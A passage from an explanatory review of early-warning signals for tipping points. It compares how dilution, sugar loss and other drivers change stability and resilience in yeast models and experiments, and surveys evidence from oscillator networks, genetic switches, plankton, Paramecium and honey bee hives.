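For example, a culture at 10,000 cells per microlitre falls to about 17 after a 600-fold dilution. It grows slowly for 9.4 hours until it reaches the threshold, then grows fast for the remaining 10.7 hours and reaches about 17,800. A culture at 1,000 falls to 1.7 and grows slowly for 17 hours, which leaves only three hours for fast growth. It ends the day at about 910, lower than it began.

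The slow phase also determines when extinction is possible. Over 20.03 hours, slow growth multiplies a population by e^(0.3 × 20.03), or about 407. At dilution factors below that, even the sparsest culture grows more than enough each day to offset dilution. This matches the experiments, in which yeast always survived at a dilution factor of 250 but could die out at 500. Sanchez and Gore included a similar threshold between slow and fast growth in their model of cultures containing cheaters, and the model reproduced the observed boundary between survival and collapse.

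### Three settings of the model

The equilibria are the densities at which f(n) = n, and the recovery rate is λ = −ln f′(n*), where n* is the stable density and f′ is the slope of f. Solving the published model for three settings gives the following values, with densities in cells per microlitre.

| Setting | Stable density | Unstable density | Resilience r | Stability λ (per day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
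| Start: DF = 600, K = 176,000 | 138,900 | 1,330 | 138,000 | 1.27 |
| More dilution: DF = 1,000, K = 176,000 | 92,000 | 12,500 | 80,000 | 0.45 |
| Lower capacity: DF = 600, K = 52,800 | 35,300 | 1,390 | 34,000 | 0.82 |

Heavier dilution costs the population 42% of its resilience and 64% of its stability. Lower capacity costs it 75% of its resilience but only 36% of its stability. The population with lower capacity can survive the loss of fewer than half as many cells as the diluted one, yet it recovers from small disturbances almost twice as fast. (Counting the share of the population lost, instead of the number of cells, would reverse their order.)

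Crowding explains the difference. In all three settings, the culture starts the day below the threshold, and the slope at equilibrium simplifies to

f′(n*) = (γ_high/γ_low)(1 − n*/K)

Suppose a culture starts the day 1% too sparse. It reaches the threshold slightly late and has less time for fast growth. Because fast growth is 4/3 as rapid as slow growth, the delay alone would increase the shortfall to 1.33%. Crowding then reduces the shortfall because it slows a sparser culture less. Only the fraction 1 − n*/K of the increased shortfall remains at the end of the day. In the starting setting the culture is 79% full, so the original 1% shortfall shrinks to 0.28%.

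Stability therefore depends on how close the culture gets to its capacity. Dilution lowers the stable density but not the capacity, so the culture ends the day only 52% full and crowding corrects deviations less strongly. Cutting the capacity lowers the two together, so the culture is still 67% full and crowding still corrects deviations quickly. Resilience depends instead on the number of cells, which falls by about three quarters when capacity is cut by 70%.

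The same formula gives the constant a for each fold. At a fold, f′ equals one, so the culture must be a quarter full and a is 2/(3K). Raising the dilution factor leaves K at 176,000, and the fold occurs at a factor of about 1,170, where a is 3.8 × 10⁻⁶. If the dilution factor stays at 600 and the capacity K falls instead, the fold occurs at a K of about 11,500, where a is 5.8 × 10⁻⁵, about 15 times larger. A straight line from the starting point to the origin has a slope of 9.2 × 10⁻⁶, between the two values. The dilution path therefore approaches the origin from below this line, and the capacity path from above it. Intermediate settings confirm that the dilution path is convex and the capacity path concave throughout.

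A manager who watched only the recovery rate could not distinguish between some populations that can recover from very different losses. At a dilution factor of 800 with full capacity, the model gives a recovery rate of 0.83 per day, almost the same as the 0.82 for the population with lower capacity. The first population can lose about 114,000 cells per microlitre and recover, but the second can lose only 34,000.

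The coefficient of variation (CV) follows a similar pattern. Boettiger added a random error to each dilution in the code, with a standard deviation σ of 15%. For small deviations, yesterday's deviation and today's dilution error both shrink by the factor s = f′(n*) during the day, so the variance of the relative deviations satisfies V = s²(V + σ²). It follows that

CV = σs/√(1 − s²)

The coefficient of variation is 4.4% at the start, 12.4% after heavier dilution and 7.4% after the cut in capacity. Heavier dilution raises it 2.8-fold while removing 42% of the resilience, whereas the cut in capacity raises it only 1.7-fold while removing 75%.

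### How accurate the model is

The exact figures are less certain than the contrast between the drivers. Dai and colleagues fitted the model to their measured equilibria in 2012, and the fitted parameters agreed well with independent measurements. The 2015 supplement uses slightly different values, which put the dilution fold at 1,170, well below the measured value of about 1,600. Boettiger's code uses values from the 2012 supplement, including growth rates of 0.309 and 0.439 per hour, which put the fold at about 1,800. These small differences matter because growth compounds over 20 hours. Raising γ_high from 0.40 to 0.439, with the other 2015 values unchanged, moves the fold from 1,170 to about 1,690.

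The contrast also holds with Boettiger's parameter values. Raising dilution from 600 to 1,000 reduces resilience by 14% and stability by 38%, while the same cut in capacity reduces them by 72% and 26%.

Boettiger raised a different objection, that growth should not switch abruptly from slow to fast at one density. An explicit model of how cells break down and share sugar would give a smoother change. With the 2015 values, if the dilution factor is below about 527, a settled culture starts the day above the threshold density and skips the slow phase. As the dilution factor rises past this value, the recovery rate drops suddenly from about 1.75 to 1.46 per day, although resilience barely changes. This drop is an artefact of the abrupt switch, and real yeast is unlikely to show it. The three settings in the table all have dilution factors above 527, so the artefact does not cause the contrast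 between them, but it would distort a simulation that began at the experiments' starting factor of 500.

### How well lower capacity stands in for sugar loss

The model has no parameter for sucrose. Boettiger tentatively treated a fall in the carrying capacity, K, as a fall in sucrose, and Dai and colleagues made the same substitution in their main simulation. Less sugar feeds fewer cells, so K should fall. But scarce sucrose also hinders growth in sparse cultures. *Sucrose Utilization in Budding Yeast* reports, for example, that single cells failed to multiply.

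Dai and colleagues therefore also simulated a fall in γ_low, the growth rate below the threshold. They call both substitutes a "crude approximation" of sugar loss and report that each gives a less convex path than dilution does. Solving the model for populations with nearly the same resilience, about 80,000 cells per microlitre, shows how far apart the paths are. The last row changes γ_high, which their simulations of sugar loss did not change.

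| Change from the starting point | Resilience r | Stability λ (per day) | Stability remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution factor raised from 600 to 1,000 | 79,500 | 0.45 | 36% |
| γ_low cut from 0.30 to 0.192 per hour | 79,800 | 0.63 | 49% |
| K cut from 176,000 to 108,000 | 79,400 | 1.09 | 86% |
| γ_high cut from 0.40 to 0.358 per hour | 80,200 | 0.47 | 37% |

Slower growth at low density preserves more stability than dilution, but much less than lower capacity. It moves the population towards the fold mainly by raising the unstable equilibrium, from 1,330 to about 51,000, while the stable density falls by only 6%. Combining slower low-density growth with lower capacity is probably closer to real sugar loss than either change alone. For example, with K at 120,000 and γ_low at 0.25, resilience is about 71,000 and the recovery rate is 0.74 per day. A dilution factor of 1,040 gives a similar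 resilience of 70,000, but a recovery rate of only 0.37 per day.

The position of the measured fold also suggests that falling capacity only partly explains the collapse. At a dilution factor of 500, the model population collapses when K falls to about 5,000, a cut of 97%. If capacity were proportional to sucrose, yeast that started at 2% sucrose would survive until the concentration fell to about 0.06%. The real populations collapsed at about 0.12%, twice that level. The model's parameters are unlikely to explain this difference, because they make the population too fragile under dilution, whereas it is too robust when sucrose falls. Slower growth in sparse cultures would make the model population collapse at a higher sucrose concentration. Capacity may also fall faster than sucrose does, which could be checked by measuring growth separately at each concentration.

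The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness in the substitution. If γ_high falls, the population follows almost the same path as under heavier dilution, because both changes leave the culture less full at the end of the day. Sugar loss could plausibly lower γ_high too, and the more it did, the less the two drivers would differ. The measured recovery rates suggest that this effect did not dominate in the experiments, since yeast losing sucrose kept more stability than yeast under heavier dilution at the same resilience.

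## When stability and resilience stop moving together

Each driver in the yeast model lowers both stability and resilience when it acts alone, even if by different amounts. Dai and colleagues found that stability and resilience can move in opposite directions when one driver improves while another worsens. In one of their simulations, dilution eased while the carrying capacity shrank. The population lost more than half of its resilience but recovered from small disturbances faster than before, so autocorrelation would have given no warning.

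### One pressure eases while another grows

The simulation lowers the dilution factor from 1,000 to 600 and the capacity K from 176,000 to 52,800 cells per microlitre, both in equal steps over 20 conditions. Solving the published model at five points along this path gives the following values.

| Dilution factor | Capacity K | Resilience r (cells per microlitre) | Stability λ (per day) | Autocorrelation time (days) |
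|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 176,000 | 79,500 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 900 | 145,200 | 75,100 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 800 | 114,400 | 65,400 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 700 | 83,600 | 51,400 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 600 | 52,800 | 33,900 | 0.82 | 1.2 |

Resilience falls by 57%, while the recovery rate rises by 81%. As in the single-driver cases, resilience follows the number of cells and stability follows how full the culture gets, which rises from 52% to 67% of capacity.

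The coefficient of variation (CV) is harder to predict because the mean density also falls, from 92,000 to 35,300. Suppose random disturbances arrive after each day's growth. If their size, measured in cells, stays constant, the CV rises 2.2-fold along the path. If they scale with the square root of density, as chance births and deaths do, it rises 1.4-fold. If they scale with density itself, it falls by 14%. The standard deviation falls in all three cases, so any rise in the CV comes from the smaller mean. A manager could detect the 62% decline in mean density by counting the population, without using any theory of tipping points. Dai and colleagues similarly suggest that, where something is already known about a system, managers should look for properties that change steadily in one direction as conditions worsen.

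They mention a possible natural case, a wild population whose habitat keeps fragmenting while people kill fewer of its members. This seems plausible, since banning hunting is usually quicker than creating new habitat. The ban would speed up recovery from small disturbances, so an analyst might conclude that it had made the population safe.

Dai and colleagues did not change both drivers together in live yeast, but their measurements include pairs of conditions in which the more resilient population is the less stable one, because the paths for dilution and sucrose differ. Gradually moving cultures from one condition in such a pair to the other would test the prediction directly.

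### Crossing contours

The simulation is one example of a more general argument. On a map with the dilution factor on one axis and capacity on the other, one set of contour lines can connect settings with equal resilience, and another can connect settings with equal stability. If the two sets coincided, every change that lowered resilience would also lower stability. Where they cross, some changes in dilution factor and capacity lower resilience but raise stability.

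Let g_r and g_λ be the directions on the map in which resilience and stability increase fastest, and let E be the environmental change. Resilience falls if g_r · E < 0, and stability rises if g_λ · E > 0. Some change E satisfies both conditions unless g_r and g_λ point in exactly the same direction.

The range of such changes can be wide. If dilution falls by 1% at the start of the simulation, resilience falls if capacity drops by more than about 1.7%, but stability rises as long as capacity drops by less than about 4%. The simulated path begins just above the lower end of this range, with capacity falling by about 1.75% for each 1% fall in dilution.

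Stability and resilience both reach zero at the fold, the line of environmental conditions along which the population collapses. Close to this line, the contours of both run nearly parallel to it, so fewer directions of environmental change raise one while lowering the other. The two therefore conflict mainly farther from the fold, where a warning would be most useful.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the same point with a toy potential, a formula for the shape of the valley in which the ball rolls:

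V(x) = αx³ − βx²

The top of the ridge is at x = 0 and the valley floor is at x = 2β/(3α), so the resilience is

r = 2β/(3α)

The curvature at the floor gives the stability:

λ = 2β

Raising α alone lowers the resilience r and leaves the recovery rate λ unchanged. With β = 0.3, for example, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 halves r from 2 to 1, while λ stays at 0.6. If α instead triples to 0.3 and β rises to 0.45, r still falls from 2 to 1, but λ rises from 0.6 to 0.9.

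The toy potential proves only that such a case is possible. Its bifurcation, at β = 0, is not a fold, and raising α alone never brings the system to that bifurcation. The model also does not connect α and β to environmental conditions. One real driver could change both parameters, so Dai and colleagues conclude that even a single driver might reduce resilience without reducing stability, although they did not observe this in yeast.

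### Cells lost or share lost

Whether the simulated population becomes more fragile depends on whether a shock removes a fixed number or a fixed proportion of cells. If a shock removes 40,000 cells per microlitre, the population at the start of the path falls from 92,000 to 52,000, well above its unstable equilibrium of 12,500, and recovers. The population at the end dies out because it has only 35,300 cells per microlitre. If the shock instead removes 90% of the cells, the population at the start falls to 9,200, below its unstable equilibrium, and dies out. The population at the end falls to 3,530, above its unstable equilibrium of 1,390, and recovers.

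Measuring resilience by the ratio of the two equilibria, which suits such proportional shocks, changes the result completely in the yeast model, as a short calculation shows. Let u be the density at equilibrium as a share of capacity, n/K. If cultures start each day below the threshold density N_c, and capacity is far above N_c, the condition for equilibrium reduces to

u^(1/3)(1 − u) = C, with C ≈ 0.00216 × (DF × K^(−1/4))^(4/3)

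The approximation leaves out a factor of 1 − N_c/K, which stays within about 0.5% of one along the simulated path. Dilution and capacity therefore affect u almost entirely through the product of the dilution factor and K^(−1/4). Easing dilution by 1% offsets a cut in capacity of about 4%, which explains the 4% limit in the contour example.

The equation has two solutions, one for each equilibrium, so C determines their ratio. C also determines the recovery rate, because λ = −ln[(4/3)(1 − u)] at the stable equilibrium. Two populations with the same C therefore have the same ratio and the same recovery rate, whichever driver produced that value of C. Solving the full model for two matched pairs confirms this.

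| Dilution factor | Capacity K | Largest share the population can lose | Stability λ (per day) | Resilience r (cells per microlitre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 176,000 | 86% | 0.45 | 79,500 |
| 600 | 22,100 | 86% | 0.45 | 10,000 |
| 808 | 176,000 | 96% | 0.82 | 113,000 |
| 600 | 52,800 | 96% | 0.82 | 33,900 |

The dilution and capacity paths coincide on a plot of stability against the ratio, as do the contours of stability and the ratio on the map of drivers. The conflict between stability and resilience in the simulation disappears. As the population comes to recover faster, the ratio rises from 7.4 at the start to 25 at the end. The largest share that the population can lose therefore rises from 86% to 96%.

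Measuring distance to the fold as a percentage change in either driver leads to the same conclusion. The rise in dilution that would cause collapse grows from 17% at the start of the path to 44% at the end, and the fall in capacity that would do so grows from 46% to 78%. By this measure, the population moves away from the fold bifurcation, as its faster recovery correctly indicates, although Dai and colleagues describe it as approaching the bifurcation because r shrinks.

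This calculation applies to the model and does not re-analyse the yeast measurements. Sugar loss probably does more than lower capacity, so the measured paths for dilution and sucrose may differ even when resilience is expressed as a ratio. Replotting the data this way would also produce larger errors, because under mild conditions the unstable density is close to the lower limit of accurate measurement. If the model's starting value of 1,330 for that density were uncertain by 500 either way, the difference between the equilibria would change by less than half a per cent, but their ratio could range from about 76 to 167.

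The ratio does not remove the conflict for every pair of drivers, either. Suppose that dilution eases from 1,000 to 600 as before, but γ_low, the growth rate of sparse cultures, falls from 0.30 to 0.192 per hour while capacity stays at 176,000. The recovery rate rises from 0.45 to 0.63 per day. The number of cells that the population can lose barely changes, but the share falls from 86% to 61%. The population also moves closer to collapse from dilution, because a 12% rise in dilution is now enough to cause it, compared with 17% before. The warning fails more clearly for this combination than for the published one, because switching to proportional shocks does not resolve the conflict. This combination is also relevant to the experiments, because scarce sugar slows the growth of sparse yeast.

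### Ridge height and the size of the noise

The depth of the valley, or barrier height, is a third measure of resilience, alongside the difference and the ratio. It is the one that matters most when a population faces a series of weak disturbances.

In the toy potential, it has the same form as near a fold:

4β³/(27α²) = λr²/6

Doubling α leaves the recovery rate unchanged but cuts the height of the ridge to a quarter. The population would then be much more likely to cross the ridge by chance, but an analyst would see no increase in the size or duration of its fluctuations around the equilibrium.

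The yeast model doesn't have exactly this shape, but λr² is a rough guide. It falls by two thirds along the simulated path, so faster recovery makes up for only part of the lost distance. This assumes that disturbances have a constant size in cells. If they scale with the population, distance is better measured on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the ratio then replaces r, and the corresponding product rises almost fivefold. Barrier height therefore does not determine whether to count cells or shares, because an analyst still has to know how the noise depends on density.

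Errors in the daily dilution are an obvious source of proportional noise in laboratory yeast. If they are the main source of noise, the population is safer at the end of the simulated path than at the start, and the declining indicators correctly reflect the lower risk. A fishery with a fixed catch quota is closer to the opposite case, because the quota removes the same number of fish whatever the size of the stock.

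### A threshold that moves while recovery stays the same

The yeast simulation needs two drivers, but other models separate recovery from resilience with one. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, describe a forest that can turn into savanna. Trees bring water up from the soil and release it into the air, which increases rainfall, so in a dry region a forest can sustain itself only above a critical level of tree cover. In their model, cover C changes as

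dC/dt = gC(1 − C) − dC, if C is above the critical level

dC/dt = −dC, if C is below it

Here g is the growth rate and d is the death rate. The forest settles at a cover of 1 − d/g and recovers at the rate g − d. Neither expression contains the critical level, which rises as the climate dries.

With g = 1 and d = 0.2, the forest covers 80% of the land and its recovery rate is 0.8. If drying raises the critical level from 20% to 70%, the largest loss that the forest can survive shrinks from 60% of the land to 10%. But the recovery rate stays at 0.8 until the critical level reaches 80% and the forest state disappears, so there is no critical slowing down. This is because growth stops abruptly at the critical level. If growth fell gradually around that level instead, recovery would slow somewhat before collapse, but if the transition were narrow, it would slow only shortly before.

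Menck and colleagues propose measuring resilience by basin stability, the share of a chosen set of starting states from which a system returns to the state of interest. If every level of cover between 0 and 100% is an equally likely starting point, the forest's basin stability falls from 80% to 30% in this example. For systems with many variables, an analyst can estimate basin stability by simulating the system from random starting states and counting how many runs return to the state of interest. With 500 runs, the standard error is below 2.3 percentage points.

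Estimates of basin stability depend on which starting states the analyst includes. Because basin stability averages over shocks in every direction, it can miss that small shocks in a few directions would cause collapse.

### Faster recovery before collapse

*Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation fall as collapse becomes more likely. Suppose that a valley becomes half as wide while its depth stays the same. Its sides grow steeper, so the recovery rate quadruples and the variance drops to a quarter. The distance to the ridge halves, which leaves the ridge height, λr²/6, unchanged. But the expected time until a chance crossing falls to a quarter, because the whole process runs four times as fast.

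They apply the idea to a population losing territory to a competitor. Its growth depends on its density within the remaining territory, and it needs a minimum density to survive. Its stable and unstable equilibria are both proportional to the territory's size. Halving the territory therefore halves the number of individuals the population can lose, while the population's recovery rate doubles. In 5,000 simulations with shrinking territory, variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half, and no population survived beyond 871 time units.

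As in the yeast model, the danger depends on the measure and on the noise. The largest share this population can lose is 40%, however small its territory becomes. Titus and colleagues kept the disturbances at a constant absolute size, so they grew relative to the population as it shrank. Rescaling their equation shows that if the disturbances scaled with the square root of the population, halving the territory would make the same process run twice as fast, and collapse would come in half the time on average. If the disturbances were weak and scaled with the population itself, halving the territory would make collapse rarer.

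Titus and colleagues acknowledge that critical speeding up can give a false alarm, because a valley that steepens as it deepens produces the same signals while the population becomes safer. If a valley both narrows and flattens, the two effects can cancel, leaving the indicators unchanged. They conclude that falling or rising variance is informative only if the analyst already has a reliable model of how the valley can change.

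### Recovery and basin size in larger systems

Similar conflicts occur in networks of oscillators, which researchers use to study power grids and nerve cells. In *Deeper but smaller*, Zhang, Skardal and colleagues (2023) simulated 83 oscillators on a ring. Each one adjusted its phase to those of its neighbours, both in pairs and in groups of three. With pairs alone, fewer than 30% of the possible "twisted" states, in which the phase changes evenly around the ring, were stable against small disturbances. Strong three-way coupling raised that share to over 80%. But when they started the strongly coupled system from 100,000 random states, it almost always settled into other, less ordered patterns, because the combined basin of the twisted states had nearly vanished even as those states became more stable locally.

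*Moderate Higher-Order Interactions Enhance Stability While Preserving Basin Structure* (Wang, Zhu and Liu, 2025) used the same model to show that the effect depends on the strength of the higher-order coupling. At moderate strengths, almost all starting states still led to a twisted state, and the share leading to each one hardly changed. As the coupling grew, noise took longer to dislodge the system from any of these states, which implies higher barriers. The basins shrank dramatically only beyond a critical strength, which was higher when pairwise coupling was stronger. Below that critical strength, local recovery can improve without the basins shrinking.

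Recovery can also slow while the basin grows. Böttcher, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Local versus global stability in dynamical systems with consecutive Hopf-Bifurcations*, studied systems in which a steady state gives way to an oscillation (a Hopf bifurcation). In their simplest model, the steady state's basin is a disc whose radius grows from 1.78 to 3.02 as the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1. The radius reaches its maximum of 3.16 when the recovery rate reaches zero.

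Slowing recovery correctly signals that the steady state is about to become unstable, but it doesn't show whether the basin of attraction is shrinking. The loss of stability has mild consequences at first, because the system starts to circle close to the steady state instead of jumping far away. Böttcher and colleagues found the same pattern in a driven oscillator and in a model of delayed frequency control in a power grid.

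Morr and colleagues compared several measures across the same models and found that they agreed in some models but not in others. In a model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, recovery slowed before the collapse, while the basin of attraction and the smallest shock that could tip the system both shrank. In a predator–prey model, recovery slowed and the basin shrank before the populations began to oscillate, but the smallest shock that could tip the system stayed about the same. When the oscillating state later vanished, its basin stability dropped suddenly from a substantial value, so basin stability would not have reliably warned of that collapse either.

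These models all have known equations, so researchers can compute local and nonlocal measures and check whether they conflict. *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis* (Datseris, Morr and colleagues, 2026) provides software that tracks every stable state it finds, along with its basin, as several parameters change along a chosen path. A fishery manager with a rough model could use it to test a path on which fishing eases while the habitat shrinks. Without a model, researchers cannot rule out such a conflict from a record of one fluctuating variable. They may also miss an ordinary fold until very late, because stable fluctuations elsewhere in the system can mask the slowing, as *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* explains.

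## Evidence from other organisms, ecosystems and machines

In the yeast comparison, dilution and sugar loss both led to a fold bifurcation, and the experiments held conditions fixed, so the speed of environmental change could not differ. The two drivers differed only in how stability and resilience changed as the fold approached. In other systems, a new driver may also bring a different kind of transition, a faster change or larger disturbances. Each of these can strengthen or weaken a warning by itself, so a later study tests the yeast result only if it varied the driver and kept these other factors the same.

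### Heat, salt and antibiotics

Yeast fed on glucose can have a sharp threshold under one driver and none under another. *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* describes experiments in which researchers kept cultures for eight days at either a fixed temperature between 37 and 44°C or a fixed salt concentration between 57 and 104.5 grams per litre. Each day they counted how many times a culture had doubled and, if it had grown, diluted it back to its starting density. They took the average over the last three days as the settled growth rate.

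Growth dropped abruptly at about 39.5°C and varied most between cultures near that temperature. As salt increased, growth slowed smoothly until it stopped, with little variation and no identifiable threshold. The researchers suggest that heat disables one or a few enzymes that growth requires, whereas cells have several ways of adjusting to salt.

An analyst who relies on rising variation as a warning under heat would therefore see almost no rise under salt. The 2015 experiments with sugar loss also gave a weaker warning, but there a threshold existed and the indicators responded less as it approached. Under salt, the decline is gradual enough to show in the growth rate itself.

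The variation near 39.5°C is weak evidence of critical slowing down. Some conditions had only three cultures, and a standard deviation estimated from three values has a standard error of about half its size. Small temperature differences also cause large differences in growth where the response is steep. If growth falls evenly from its full rate to zero over 1°C, a difference of 0.2°C between two water baths changes growth by a fifth of the full rate. The recovery times are more convincing. After the move from 30°C, cultures at 37 to 39°C resumed growth quickly, those at 39.5 to 40.5°C resumed only after a long lag, and hotter ones never recovered.

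The same team exposed the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to 40 concentrations of each of ten antibiotics. Growth fell sharply with ciprofloxacin, streptomycin and kanamycin, but gradually with chloramphenicol and spectinomycin. The way a drug works did not predict the shape of the decline, which differed between kanamycin and spectinomycin even though both act on the same part of the cell's protein-making machinery. These cultures grew for only 24 hours, so a sharp drop shows that growth is sensitive to the dose, but not that the population has a tipping point.

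### Disturbances that a driver makes dangerous

Heat and salt can also be brief disturbances while something else is the driver. Axelrod, Sanchez and Gore (2015), in *Phenotypic states become increasingly sensitive to perturbations near a bifurcation*, used them this way on genetic switches, which are groups of genes that can stay either on or off under the same conditions. One was the GAL network, which lets yeast use the sugar galactose. The driver was galactose concentration, and lowering it brought cells closer to the point where the network switches off.

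The researchers started with cells whose network was on and moved them to 0.4%, 0.1% or 0.08% galactose. They then exposed the cells to glucose, ethanol, salt or heat for 12 hours and let them recover for another 12. Glucose and ethanol switched off more cells when the cells were closer to the transition, but salt and heat did not. Cells at the same driver level can therefore be fragile to one disturbance and robust to another.

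A second switch, an artificial one in which two genes repress each other, suggests why. Near the transition, cells in one of its two states became more sensitive to all four disturbances, but cells in the other state did not become more sensitive to any of them. Salt, ethanol and heat pushed these cells further into the state they were already in. Losing resilience makes a system more sensitive only to disturbances that push it towards the boundary of its basin.

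The artificial switch also showed resilience falling without a warning. As the researchers raised the concentration of the driver, a drug, from 2 to 8 nanograms per millilitre, the boundary moved closer to the cells' stable state. A day of salt switched almost no cells at the lowest concentration and nearly all at the highest, yet the CV in fluorescence between cells did not increase and the mean hardly changed. The loss of the most extreme cells cannot explain the steady CV, because only about 0.5% of undisturbed cells switched. However, cells may differ for reasons unrelated to how fast they recover, so the CV may have been a poor measure of stability here.

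Axelrod and colleagues used only one driver for each switch. Their experiment shows that the type of disturbance matters and that the CV can miss a loss of resilience, but it provides no evidence that a different driver would have given a better warning.

### Transitions that call for different indicators

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes divide transitions into four types by cause and explain which indicators to expect before each. The last column below adds measurements suited to each mechanism.

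| Cause | What happens | Variance and autocorrelation beforehand | Other useful measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation | A slowly worsening driver removes the stable state | Usually rise | Recovery from small test disturbances |
| Noise | Random fluctuations carry the system over the ridge | No systematic rise, but variance grows if the noise does | Size of outside disturbances |
| Rate | The stable state moves faster than the system can follow | Little change or a slight fall | Speed of the driver and the system's lag behind it |
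| Shock | One large event pushes the system over the ridge | No change | Resilience and the frequency of large events |

The signals differ even among bifurcations. Before a Hopf bifurcation, for example, growing oscillations can replace the steady rise in autocorrelation. Slowing down can also precede a mild, reversible change, so it does not by itself show that a collapse is coming. Because some systems recover faster before collapse, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend testing for both falling and rising indicators unless a model of the system predicts the direction.

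When noise causes the transition, variance can rise because the disturbances have grown, which also makes a transition more likely. The expected wait before a chance crossing grows exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by the variance of the noise. If the exponent is 10, disturbances that are 20% larger reduce it to 6.9 and cut the expected wait by a factor of about 21. They also raise the system's variance by 44%. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call such a rise a false positive because no bifurcation is near, but a manager would be wrong to dismiss it.

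The near-fold equation can illustrate a transition that depends on speed. Suppose that changing conditions move both equilibria upwards at speed v and keep the distance between them constant:

dx/dt = μ − (x − vt)²

If y = x − vt is the system's position relative to the moving equilibria, then

dy/dt = μ − v − y²

As long as v is less than μ, the system can follow the stable equilibrium at a constant lag. If v exceeds μ, it falls further behind until it passes the unstable equilibrium and collapses. Yet if the driver were held fixed at any moment, the system would still have a stable equilibrium with the same recovery rate, 2√μ. Fluctuations around the lagging position decay at the rate 2√(μ − v), so indicators would rise if the driver accelerated gradually. If the driver jumped from a slow to a fast pace, they would have little time to rise.

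The speed and noise of a driver also affect when a system collapses. Willcock, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Earlier collapse of Anthropocene ecosystems driven by multiple faster and noisier drivers*, varied both in four ecosystem models. In a model of deforestation on Easter Island, the median collapse came after 1,179 years when tree clearance increased slowly and after 838 years when it increased two thirds faster. Clearance had risen about 18% further by the time of collapse in the faster case, so how close a given level of clearance is to collapse depends on how fast clearance is increasing. With the slower driver, strong fluctuations alone brought collapse forward by 12% to 34% across the four models. These simulations show when collapse occurs, but not how well any indicator would have warned of it.

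### A gradual pollutant and a sudden predator

*Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* (Cerini, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) compared two drivers in *Paramecium caudatum*, a single-celled pond organism, but the drivers also acted at different speeds. The researchers added a little more copper each day to ten of 30 small containers, put five predatory flatworms into each of another ten, and left the rest as controls. A camera on a robotic arm filmed every container every three hours, and software measured the number, length and swimming speed of the organisms. The researchers analysed 27 populations, leaving out a control that collapsed and two populations that survived the predators.

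Organisms exposed to copper began to swim more slowly about two generations before the population collapsed, and then became shorter. The coefficient of variation (CV) of abundance rose above that of the controls 1.13 generations, or 26 hours, before collapse, which the researchers defined as a fall below 10% of the earlier population. When predators were present, the population began to fall immediately, and swimming speed and body length showed no clear trend. The CV fluctuated widely and was above the control level from the start, so it did not indicate that collapse was approaching.

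This difference between the two causes of decline has three possible explanations. Predators and copper may affect stability differently, the sudden arrival of predators may have left no time for a signal to build up, or the two may have caused different kinds of transition. Cerini and colleagues favour the speed and intensity of the predation as an explanation, but also note that the populations may not have undergone a transition that such indicators can detect. Adding predators gradually to some containers and a large dose of copper at once to others would separate the effect of speed from that of the type of stress.

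Another difficulty is that the researchers calculated the CV in a moving window. A shrinking population has a high CV in such a window unless the analyst first removes the trend. A steady fall from 100 individuals to 50 gives a CV of 0.19 even with no random fluctuation. The decline itself could therefore explain the immediate rise in CV under predators. It is less likely to explain the copper signal, which appeared before abundance differed detectably from the controls.

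### Weak warnings in lakes and beehives

Records from lakes suggest that natural declines rarely fit the theory behind the indicators. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) examined total phytoplankton and total zooplankton in nine lakes. They looked for an abrupt change over time, a matching break in the response to environmental conditions, two distinct clusters of densities and signs of hysteresis. Only four of the 18 records met these criteria for a critical transition, and no lake met them for both groups of plankton.

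The researchers then tested the indicators on separate records for each genus of plankton, 44 from groups that underwent a critical transition and 242 from groups that did not. The best type of method, which combined several records and added new data step by step, had a 71% probability of classifying yearly data correctly (95% interval 47% to 87%), so even this result is compatible with guessing. For standard indicators in a moving window, the probability was only 29%. One version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of approaching transitions in monthly data, but correctly classified only 20% of the records without one. If anything, these figures overstate performance, because O’Brien and colleagues had chosen the data preparation that worked best on the lakes with transitions.

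The lake results do not show that some drivers give weaker warnings than others. Nobody controlled the drivers, and the analysis combined water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus into a single environmental index, so it did not compare lakes that changed because of warming with lakes that changed because of nutrients. The poor results are evidence that suitable transitions are scarce and monitoring data are limited.

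Honey bees provide a more controlled comparison between collapse and survival, but again with one driver. In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) analysed temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten Italian hives in 2018. Five hives had heavy infestations of the parasitic mite *Varroa destructor* and eventually collapsed, while treatment kept the other five nearly free of mites.

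The researchers scored how well trends in each indicator separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Indicator | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but similar trends appeared in healthy ones. The fall in mean temperature distinguished the two groups slightly better. With five hives in each group and one score per hive, the results would vary around 0.5 by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so even 0.66 is weak evidence of predictive value.

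Proverbio and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which involves a choice between drivers. In their colony models, the healthy population shrinks smoothly to zero as foragers die faster, instead of vanishing at a fold, so the mean is a natural warning sign. Simulated records one year long gave no lasting significant trend in variance or autocorrelation, however often the researchers sampled them. Significant trends took about 1,600 days to emerge, which is far too long for a beekeeper to wait. Hive temperature also tracks colony strength poorly. In some hives it stayed stable while the colony shrank, and in others it fell while the colony held steady or grew.

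### Machines that lose control

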